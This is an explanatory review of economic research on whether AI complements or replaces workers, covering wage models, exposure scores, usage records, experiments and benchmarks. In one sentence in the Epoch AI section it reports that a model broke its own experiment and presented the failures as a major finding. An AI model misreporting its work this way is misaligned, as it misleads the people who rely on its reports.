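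High and rising pay may therefore precede a fall, as in Autor and Thompson's model. If the breakthrough comes later, more computing has built up to complement workers, so their pay climbs higher and then drops further. The cost of AI gives some warning where AI can already do the work but costs more than a person, because those workers are safe only until the price comes down. Pay could fall without warning where AI cannot yet do the work, since there is no AI price to compare with wages.

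Average pay can also be a misleading sign of whether AI is replacing workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which a job survives as long as some part of it still needs a person. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs are left, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

Restrepo presents the two transitions as extremes. In *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a complicated mixture, with computing limiting the automation of some tasks and algorithms limiting that of others. They also doubt that computing will grow as reliably as he assumes. Microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can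 already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate may not apply to general-purpose AI models, because many firms share their development costs.

### Whether workers as a whole lose

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose one per cent of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before AGI. With constant returns, they would make one per cent of the old output, which equals one per cent of the old wages. The move could not raise total output, because in a competitive economy workers are already employed where they are most productive. These workers must therefore have been adding at least one per cent of the old wages to output before they moved, and their pay equals what they added.

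The old economy in this proof has no computing. Thompson and colleagues object that workers start from today's partial automation, and that completing it may not benefit them. The proof and the objection can both be right, as in the two-task example, where workers end up with 100. That is twice what they would earn without computers, but only a fifth of the 500 they earned just before the breakthrough. The proof also concerns the sum of wages, so it does not rule out losses for particular groups.

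The argument fails altogether if production needs land, energy or anything else in limited supply, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of such resources. He adds that wages and the returns to land would still rise in total, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

Barnett argues that scarcity of this kind could push wages below what a person needs to survive. In his model, if land is fixed in supply and receives 10 per cent of income, wages halve when AI multiplies the effective number of workers by 1,000 and capital grows by as much. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it plausibly will for many years. But he expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually, since even one per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129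 over 30,000 years. AI may also need less energy than a person doing the same work, so wages could keep falling below what people can live on. He guesses that the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these figures do not come from the model.

Wages can fall even without scarce land if machines that work alone draw capital away from the equipment people use. In Trammell's model, goods can be produced with capital alone or with capital and labour together. If capital and labour split the income equally when used together, doubling the productivity of the stand-alone machines cuts workers' equipment by three quarters and their pay by half. Pay can still rise if the technology people work with also improves quickly enough.

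### If some work always needs people

Restrepo's result for the labour share depends on the assumption that a finite amount of computing can do any work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats that as an open question. It ranks tasks by complexity, interpreted as the computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that the maximum complexity AI can handle rises exponentially. The tasks are tiny, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, so new occupations only recombine old tasks, and inventing new jobs does not by itself create work that AI cannot do. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse to what a unit of capital earns.

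If there is no maximum, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with how fast capital accumulates. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, faster automation makes wages grow faster as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain beyond AI. There are so few of these tasks that some people have to compete with machines for the other tasks, which lowers everyone's pay to what the machines earn.

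Wages can boom before they collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise faster and faster until AI can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before AI can do 91 per cent. A sharp fall in wages would not prove that the loss was permanent. In a simulation where AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of tasks remains, wages collapse and then begin to grow again around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce.

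These numbers are illustrative. Trammell objects that theory does not determine where wages settle once machines can fully substitute for people, and that equally defensible ways of extrapolating from today's economy give very different answers. In Korinek and Suh's extensions of the model, wages start rising again after the collapse if AI speeds up innovation enough. If a resource in fixed supply receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in a scenario where they would otherwise rise forever.

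People may choose to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. But a government that slowed automation to maximise wage growth would eventually give up almost all the output full automation could deliver. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a person. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

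Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to watch struggle. They concede that such work need not stop growth, since AI may only have to do enough of the economy's tasks for output to keep expanding. Their stronger objection to Restrepo's conclusion is that as people grow richer, they spend a larger part of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment, which his assumption of constant returns rules out. If more and more of that money went to services that people insist on getting from other people, labour's share of income would not have to vanish.

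*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification of AI's work is the bottleneck, so growth depends on its cost, and that expanding AI labour without that verification would produce output that only looks valuable. Verification is itself work, so under Restrepo's premise AI could do that too. The disagreement is about whether the premise holds for verification.

### Markets without bargaining or politics

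Restrepo, like Korinek and Suh, assumes competitive markets in which workers earn exactly what they add to output. Nobody bargains in these models, so the models cannot show workers losing bargaining power before they lose pay. Market power could raise or lower wages. If a few companies kept computing expensive, people would cost more to replace, but employers with few rivals could pay people less than the computing needed to replace them would cost. Trammell argues that the results would keep the same direction as long as wages stay within some fraction or multiple of what workers add. Thompson and colleagues are less confident that wages would stay in that range, because the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power and change how income is distributed. Testing that possibility requires evidence about politics, which none of these models contains.

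These models, like the standard ones, leave out unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, includes workers' search for new jobs in a model that runs only to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay is 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations than it would be without AI and 34 per cent higher in all others, partly because the model excludes rapid progress in robotics. This model, too, leaves out politics. Its scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects in economic data so far are consistent with both a modest change and the beginning of an extreme one.

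## Exposure scores and records of how AI is used

The models in the last two sections start from a given set of tasks that AI can do. To identify such tasks in real occupations, researchers rate the tasks in each job and combine the ratings into an exposure score. AI companies also publish records of what people use their systems for. Both the scores and the records show where AI can be used in a job, but not whether the worker gains or loses.

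### Making a score

Most scores use O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of 923 occupations. The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task gets 1 point if a chatbot could do this alone, half a point if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is a weighted average of these ratings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight each task by its estimated share of working time:

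score = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × rating)

With invented numbers for a translator, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft translations | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Match terms to a client's private database | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Discuss meaning and style with clients | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | 0.55 |

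This does not mean that AI can do 55 per cent of the job. If AI exactly halved the time needed for the first two tasks, it would save the translator 35 per cent of their time, or only 20 per cent without the additional software.

The half point is a choice about how much credit to give software that may not exist yet. The translator scores 0.40 with no credit and 0.70 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues counted American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on Eloundou's ratings. They got 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Anyone who quotes a number of exposed jobs should therefore state the weight used.

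### Abilities, patents and time saved

Two older methods of scoring occupations don't involve time. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, to the human abilities listed in O*NET, such as understanding speech. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on the linked abilities. Webb (2020) compared task descriptions with the text of AI patents, so an occupation scores high if inventors have patented AI methods for doing its tasks.

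These scores cover different technologies. Webb's depends on what companies choose to patent, while Eloundou's covers language models and the software around them but not robots. Researchers often put such scores on a common scale to compare results, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean they measure the same thing.

The scores tend to agree on which occupations rank highest. A research review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the measures converge on high-wage jobs. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between its score, which covers AI agents, and that of Felten and colleagues. Some of this agreement may arise because the scores use the same O*NET descriptions.

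A better test of exposure scores is whether they predict how workers use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers ten typical tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Exposure explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. AI use also varied widely among workers doing the same task, and no more than 70 per cent used it for any task.

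Ratings also go out of date. Researchers still use Eloundou's 2023 ratings in 2026, although AI has changed greatly since then. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose validity and need regular updates. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models re-rate all the tasks for current systems, using recent news, research and facts about working conditions, then weighted the models' answers to fit actual use of Anthropic's model Claude. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 because they work in real time and in person, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

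The new ratings predict use better than the old ones, but still not well. Among tasks that Eloundou's ratings count as feasible, the old ratings rank a task for which people used Claude above one for which they didn't about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The new ratings do so about 64 per cent of the time.

The choice of rater affects the number of workers counted as exposed more than it affects the broad ranking. The seven models gave average ratings ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 for the same tasks and instructions. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compared three other models as raters and found that its score's broad relationship with older measures held for all three.

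### Equal scores, opposite results

Two occupations with the same exposure score can fare very differently. Anthropic's January 2026 report on Claude use calculated which tasks would remain in an occupation if the ones Claude already performs were removed. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

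Suppose, for illustration, that each occupation has 100 workers and a score of 0.5, because AI halves the time needed for half of the work. The job then takes 75 per cent of the time it did, so each worker can serve a third more customers. With wages constant and all savings passed on, the price falls by a quarter. Bessen's formula then gives these results:

| | Property managers | Travel agents |
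|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work that mostly remains | Negotiating contracts | Selling tickets, taking payments |
| Price elasticity of demand (assumed) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Customers served, relative to before | 154% | 115% |
| Workers needed | 115 | 87 |

Pay may also diverge, as in Autor and Thompson's model, because few people negotiate well and almost anyone can take a payment. If property managers were paid more, the price would fall by less than a quarter and jobs would grow more slowly. The exposure score doesn't include any of this information.

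Demand for an occupation also depends on how AI exposure is spread across its tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2010 to 2023 to separate an occupation's average exposure from the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks. High average exposure reduced firms' demand for the occupation. Concentration offset some of the loss because workers could shift their effort to the tasks AI did not affect.

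### Adjusting scores for complementarity

Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2023) tried to make the exposure score reflect whether AI would replace or assist workers. They scaled down Felten and colleagues' score for occupations in which people seem likely to stay in charge. They judged this from O*NET data on working conditions and training, including how serious mistakes are, whether workers are responsible for other people's health, and how much they talk to people face to face. Surgeons, judges and clerical workers are all highly exposed, but complementarity is high for surgeons and judges and low for clerical workers.

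The adjustment makes some sense, since hospitals will hand over surgery more slowly than filing. But it is a forecast about which jobs society will reserve for people, and laws and customs can change. It also treats long training as protection, which is wrong if AI takes over the tasks the training was for. And because the adjusted score ignores customer demand, it would still rank the property managers and travel agents incorrectly if their working conditions looked alike.

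### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Records of use can show what people do with AI instead of what they could do. The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses samples of anonymised conversations with Claude. Software matches each conversation to the O*NET task closest to it in meaning. Claude then answers questions about the transcript, including which of five types of interaction it fits best:

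| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion | Automating use |
| Feedback loop | The user reports back on the result and Claude corrects it | Automating use |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmenting use |
| Validation | Claude checks the user's work | Augmenting use |
| Learning | Claude explains something | Augmenting use |

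Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. Anthropic's June 2026 report classifies a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, as a feedback loop, and therefore as automating use. The conversation could easily have been classified as task iteration if the user had stronger opinions about the email.

Anthropic can check some classifications. For its programming tool, Claude Code, it compared Claude's descriptions of sessions with automatic records of whether any code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that Claude labelled as writing or changing code. There is no such record of whether the user's employer needed fewer people afterwards.

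### The trend so far

On Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, the shares in Anthropic's January report moved as follows:

| Sample | Augmenting use | Automating use | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | about 47% | about 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automating use briefly overtook augmenting use and then fell back. In February 2026 the augmenting share rose slightly again, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report.

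Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of use as automating in August 2025, but that share had fallen sharply by February 2026. Some of the fall may reflect a change in what counts as one interaction. Claude Code had grown to a large part of the business data, and it splits one programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately.

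The most recent report, from June 2026, includes a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decides on its own. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when they do the same kind of work. For example, the median blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap remains when the same model does the work, so people's willingness to delegate depends on the product's design as well as on what AI can do.

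Other companies' data suggest less automation, though their definitions differ. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues at Google (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models. A Google economist told Axios (2026) that less than 10 per cent seemed aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that the study found use in 68 per cent of occupations, but that in the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21 per cent of tasks passed the study's threshold.

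*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) separates what the user is trying to do from what the AI does. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the user is trying to operate office equipment, while the AI is doing a trainer's work. The AI can therefore assist one occupation and do part of another's work in the same conversation, so a single label for the conversation can't describe both.

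### A score built from use

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combine Eloundou's ratings with Claude records into a score called observed exposure. A task counts if it is rated feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude completely and half weight if they only get help with it. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by working time. If the translator's drafting meets both conditions and takes up 40 per cent of working time, it adds 0.40 to the score when people mostly delegate it and 0.20 when they work through it with Claude.

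Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers reach 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks and lifeguards. In computing and mathematical occupations, Eloundou's ratings give 94 per cent, while observed exposure is only 33 per cent. The gap can come from slow adoption, legal limits or use of other companies' AI. For example, language models could speed up authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

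The half weight counts assistance as half a replacement, so help from AI can only raise the score, even if it also raises demand for the worker. The score is also not an independent check on Eloundou's ratings, because a task rated infeasible cannot count, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* makes the same point about measures of this kind.

### Delegating can help a worker, and assistance can replace one

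Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs ten hours to write a report. She has AI write the first draft, which saves four hours, and cuts her price from $1,000 to $600. If orders then double, she has 12 hours of work for every ten she had before. Anthropic's method would classify her conversations with AI as automation, even though AI has increased demand for her labour.

Now suppose a junior colleague who earns $30 an hour could not previously write such a report. With AI explaining each step, he can write it in 15 hours at a cost of $450, and the specialist loses the order. AI complements the junior and substitutes for the specialist, but the record includes only the junior's conversations, which are all classified as augmenting use.

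People seem to use AI for work outside their occupation. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* describes OpenAI data showing this, although the company cautions that the work still needs specialists' judgement and review. Chat records often don't contain the user's occupation, so this work can be misread. If a shop owner drafts a contract with AI, a classifier may count it as legal work, and a researcher could mistake the shop owner for a lawyer getting help.

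Another reason automated business use is ambiguous is that it may not replace anyone. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated sales outreach and market monitoring each at least doubled their share of Claude's business traffic. Some firms may have taken this work from employees, while others may be sending emails they would never have paid anyone to write.

Anthropic's June report linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about their future pay and their chances of finding a new job, and were more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. This fits the example of the specialist. But people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. The survey also reached only people who still use Claude regularly, about 30 per cent of them in computing and mathematical occupations, so it could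 not reach former colleagues whose work they now do with AI.

### One company's users and a fixed list of tasks

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show how much Claude's users differ from the workforce. Computing and mathematical work makes up 32 per cent of consumer conversations but only 3.4 per cent of American jobs, while food preparation makes up 0.7 per cent of conversations and 8.8 per cent of jobs. When they weighted each occupation by its share of the workforce, the top of the observed exposure ranking changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

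More conversations from the same users cannot correct this. The users also change, so a score can change even when the work does not. Between the first and fifth releases of the Claude data, fourteen months apart, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut ran the same employment study with scores from consumer data and with scores from business data. They estimated job losses in exposed occupations with the consumer scores and gains with the business scores, although the gains were not statistically significant.

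Assigning conversations to tasks adds its own errors. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to the task of editing written materials, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Lawyers and scientists edit too, but O*NET describes their work as preparing legal documents or writing up research. The survey avoids this problem by asking about people's occupations, though it relies on their memory and covers only ten tasks per person.

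The task list limits all of these measures. O*NET updates its occupations in rotation, so descriptions differ in age, and a new task such as checking the work of AI agents cannot appear in a score until someone adds it to the list. Exposure scores can therefore include tasks that people may lose but omit the new tasks that create the reinstatement effect. This seriously biases them towards pessimism as measures of whether AI is replacing workers.

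### What a rising automating share would show

The automating share can rise or fall without anyone changing how they work. Suppose 45 of 100 conversations on a website are automating, and 20 of those move to a separate programming tool. The website's share drops to 25 out of 80, or 31 per cent, although people delegate as much as before. With Claude, programming has moved in this way from the website data to the business data. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and iterated more than newer users, so an influx of new users can raise the share.

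A rise would be more informative if it appeared within the same tasks, among the same firms and across all the products they use. It would then show that people increasingly trust AI with complete tasks, which is a precondition for AI replacing people at those tasks. This trust could appear in usage records long before it appeared in employment statistics. Whether it also reduces demand for an occupation depends on what workers do with the time they save and how many more orders come in.

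A flat or falling share would not by itself rule out replacement. The share falls when juniors use AI to take over specialists' work, and workers who lose their jobs stop producing conversations. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to link the records to the hours that firms pay for in each occupation, including the hours of people who never use AI.

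## Experiments: does a person still add anything?

Usage records show people working with AI, but not how well either would have done alone. Experiments can measure this. The most direct test of complementarity compares a person alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. AI complements the worker at that task only while the two together produce more value than AI alone, by more than the worker costs.

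Many experiments leave out AI working alone, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a translator charges $200 to translate a contract from scratch and $80 to correct an AI draft, and the draft itself costs almost nothing. The fewer errors the translation contains, the more it is worth to the client:

| Who does the work | Value with an early AI | Value with a better AI | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
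| Translator alone | $400 | $400 | $200 |
| AI alone | $300 | $380 | about $0 |
| Translator correcting AI | $420 | $430 | $80 |

With the early AI, the translator adds $120 of value for an $80 fee, so the client keeps paying. With the better AI, the translator adds only $50, so the client is better off dropping the translator's check, even though the pair still produces the best translation. An experiment that only compared translators with and without AI would find a gain of $20 in the first case and $30 in the second, so AI would appear to help translators more in the case where they are no longer worth their fee.

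### The first experiments

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. Everyone did the first task without AI, and a random half then got access to ChatGPT for the second. That half took 40 per cent less time than the others, and graders rated their texts 18 per cent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. An earlier version of the paper reports that about two thirds of the participants with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited.

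*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. An AI tool suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the least experienced agents. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

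Later studies found gains of similar size. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. But more than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. For complex tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more.

### Why large gains for novices are ambiguous

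Suppose novice support agents solve two problems an hour and earn $20, while experts solve three and earn $30. Each problem then costs the employer $10. If AI makes the novices 30 per cent faster but doesn't change the experts' speed, a problem costs about $7.70 with a novice and still $10 with an expert. AI has complemented the novices, but the employer now has a reason to replace experts with them. Data on the experts alone wouldn't show this threat, because their results haven't changed.

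Novices may not keep the benefit either. If AI lets almost anyone do the work, more people will apply for it and pay may fall, as Autor and Thompson's expertise model predicts. An employer could also respond to the time saved by hiring fewer juniors, which only payroll records can show.

The novices' gains may not come from their own work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn of "passive pasting", in which workers hand in AI output unchanged. If AI alone scores 70 and everyone pastes its answer, a novice who would have scored 50 gains 20 points and an expert who would have scored 68 gains two. None of the workers adds anything, although AI appears to help the weakest most. Comparing their scores with the score of AI alone would reveal this.

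### Three-way comparisons

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people, AI and the pair. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. By the second comparison, pairing helped where people were better than AI and hurt where AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 and the pair 90. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, AI 73 and the pair 69. A person who overrules AI at the wrong moments lowers the quality of the work, so the employer would be worse off even if that person were unpaid.

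These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them tested decisions. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and the pairs did relatively better on those. The average is therefore weak evidence about writing or programming with current models.

Doctors have since taken part in similar trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. The same group's *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025) tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, but they did no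 better than GPT-4 alone, which scored 0.9 points higher with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Without the comparison to GPT-4 alone, the second trial would have seemed to show that physicians and GPT-4 complement each other.

In both trials, however, someone had already examined the patient and written up the case. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this preparation matters. Given a complete written case, AI models alone named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. When 1,298 members of the British public played the patient and described the symptoms to the same models, the participants named a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group without AI. "AI alone" results often depend on the work of whoever prepared the question, and a clinic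 that dismissed its doctors would still have to get that work done.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test because events show who was right. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93 per cent of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

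Other evidence supports this. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark in July. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

Neither comparison included people forecasting with AI, so neither shows whether the professionals still add anything. That depends on how different their mistakes are. If a person and a bot are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by

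(1 − r) / 2

where r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, the reduction is 50 per cent, and adding the person is very valuable despite the tie. If r is 0.9, because both rely on the same news and reason in much the same way, the reduction is 5 per cent and the person may not be worth paying. Less accurate partners can make a forecast worse. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best bots did.

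### Whole pieces of work

Most of the experiments above used tasks that take minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built for OpenAI, uses longer work from 44 occupations. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and the like. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees each task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a professional.

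Gizmodo reported that in the first round of GDPval, in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons with professionals' work on a subset of 220 tasks. In later results the best model reached about 74 per cent, so graders preferred the professional's version in about a quarter of cases. OpenAI no longer seems to treat GDPval as a main measure. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, omit GDPval and list harder tests of office work, such as AutomationBench, on which the model scored 41.4 per cent.

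A model's output can win a comparison on GDPval and still not be ready to use. The Decoder noted that models scored much better on spreadsheets and slides than on plain text, and suspected that tidy formatting swayed the graders. The tasks are also well specified, so somebody has already decided what to produce. Like the forecasting tournament, the ranking compares a professional with AI but does not include a professional working with AI.

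Epoch AI set a harder standard by asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. In the October 2026 version, six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new hire, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average.

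Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. An employee who caught that would save the whole project, which is worth far more than one checklist item. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Because the test excludes such tasks, the average score understates how much of the work AI has taken over.

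The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can take over an employee's work.

### Errors, checking and responsibility

Equal quality on a task doesn't settle who gets the work, because employers also pay for mistakes. Suppose a person prepares a financial report for $300 and makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases. AI does it for $10 with errors in 4 per cent, and a human check adds $60 and cuts the error rate to 0.5 per cent. The expected cost of a report is then:

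| Cost of a serious error | Person alone | AI alone | AI with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $310 | $50 | $75 |
| $20,000 | $500 | $810 | $170 |

The check saves money once an error costs more than about $1,700. The same AI can therefore replace people at a firm where mistakes cost little but not at one where they cost a lot. If AI's own error rate fell below 0.8 per cent, AI alone would be cheapest in both rows.

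Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, use a more detailed version of this comparison. They count absence and staff turnover among the risks of employing people, and legal breaches and damage to reputation among the risks of AI. They also spread the cost of developing an AI system over all its uses. In the simplest version of their model, a task goes entirely to either people or AI, whichever is cheaper, so slow progress that makes AI slightly cheaper can move the whole task from people to AI at once.

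The same model shows why sharing a task is weak evidence that people and AI complement each other. A hospital may keep a doctor on every diagnosis because the law requires a responsible person, even if the doctor never improves the result. In that case, the doctor's job depends on the law staying in place. Banerjee and colleagues take the tasks as given and leave out wages and total employment, so the model predicts who does a task but not how many people have jobs.

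Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. If an expert checks every AI result and redoes the unacceptable ones from scratch, the expected time per task is

time to check + share rejected × time to do the task

If a task takes an expert six hours and 30 per cent of the AI's results are rejected, a one-hour check brings the expert's average time down to 2.8 hours. If checking takes four and a half hours, the average is 6.3 hours, and the expert would finish sooner without the AI. Checking time is one reason success rates can mislead. Epoch AI points out that a widely quoted measure of how long a task AI can complete, from the evaluator METR, is based on a 50 per cent success rate. Few employers would leave work unchecked at that rate.

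Tests of single tasks also don't measure the work of connecting tasks, such as noticing that the client's request has changed since the first draft. AI could therefore match professionals on most of a job's separate tasks and still be unable to do the job. As in the O-ring model, a person who connects tasks well becomes more valuable as AI improves at everything else.

### What experiments leave out

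An experimenter decides how many tasks there are and who does them, while in a market both depend on price. Noy and Zhang's participants needed 40 per cent less time, which would let each of them write two thirds more. As with the ten translators, the number of writers would stay the same only if orders also grew by two thirds. Measurements of speed and quality can't show whether orders would grow that much, or whether an employer would respond by hiring.

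Experiments also usually add AI to an existing job. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that reorganising work around AI is the slowest stage of adoption, takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that traditional companies often change little even when individuals become more productive. Reorganising may take less than decades if AI can help with it. Either way, an experiment that keeps today's job descriptions could miss both the jobs that a reorganised firm would no longer need and the new ones it would create.

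Job adverts provide some of the missing evidence about demand. Mäkelä and Stephany (2025), in *Complement or substitute?*, analysed 12 million American vacancies from 2018 to 2023. Where demand for AI skills doubled in an industry, demand for skills they classed as complementary, such as teamwork and analytical thinking, was about 5 per cent higher, even in jobs that did not involve AI. Demand for those they classed as replaceable, such as translation and basic data work, fell modestly. They estimated that the complementary effect was up to 1.7 times as large as the substitution effect. But they classified the skills in advance, listing 71 as complementary and only 18 as replaceable, and counted an advert towards a group if it mentioned just one skill from it. Most of the adverts also predate ChatGPT, and an advert doesn't show whether anyone was hired.

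## Payroll and hiring records

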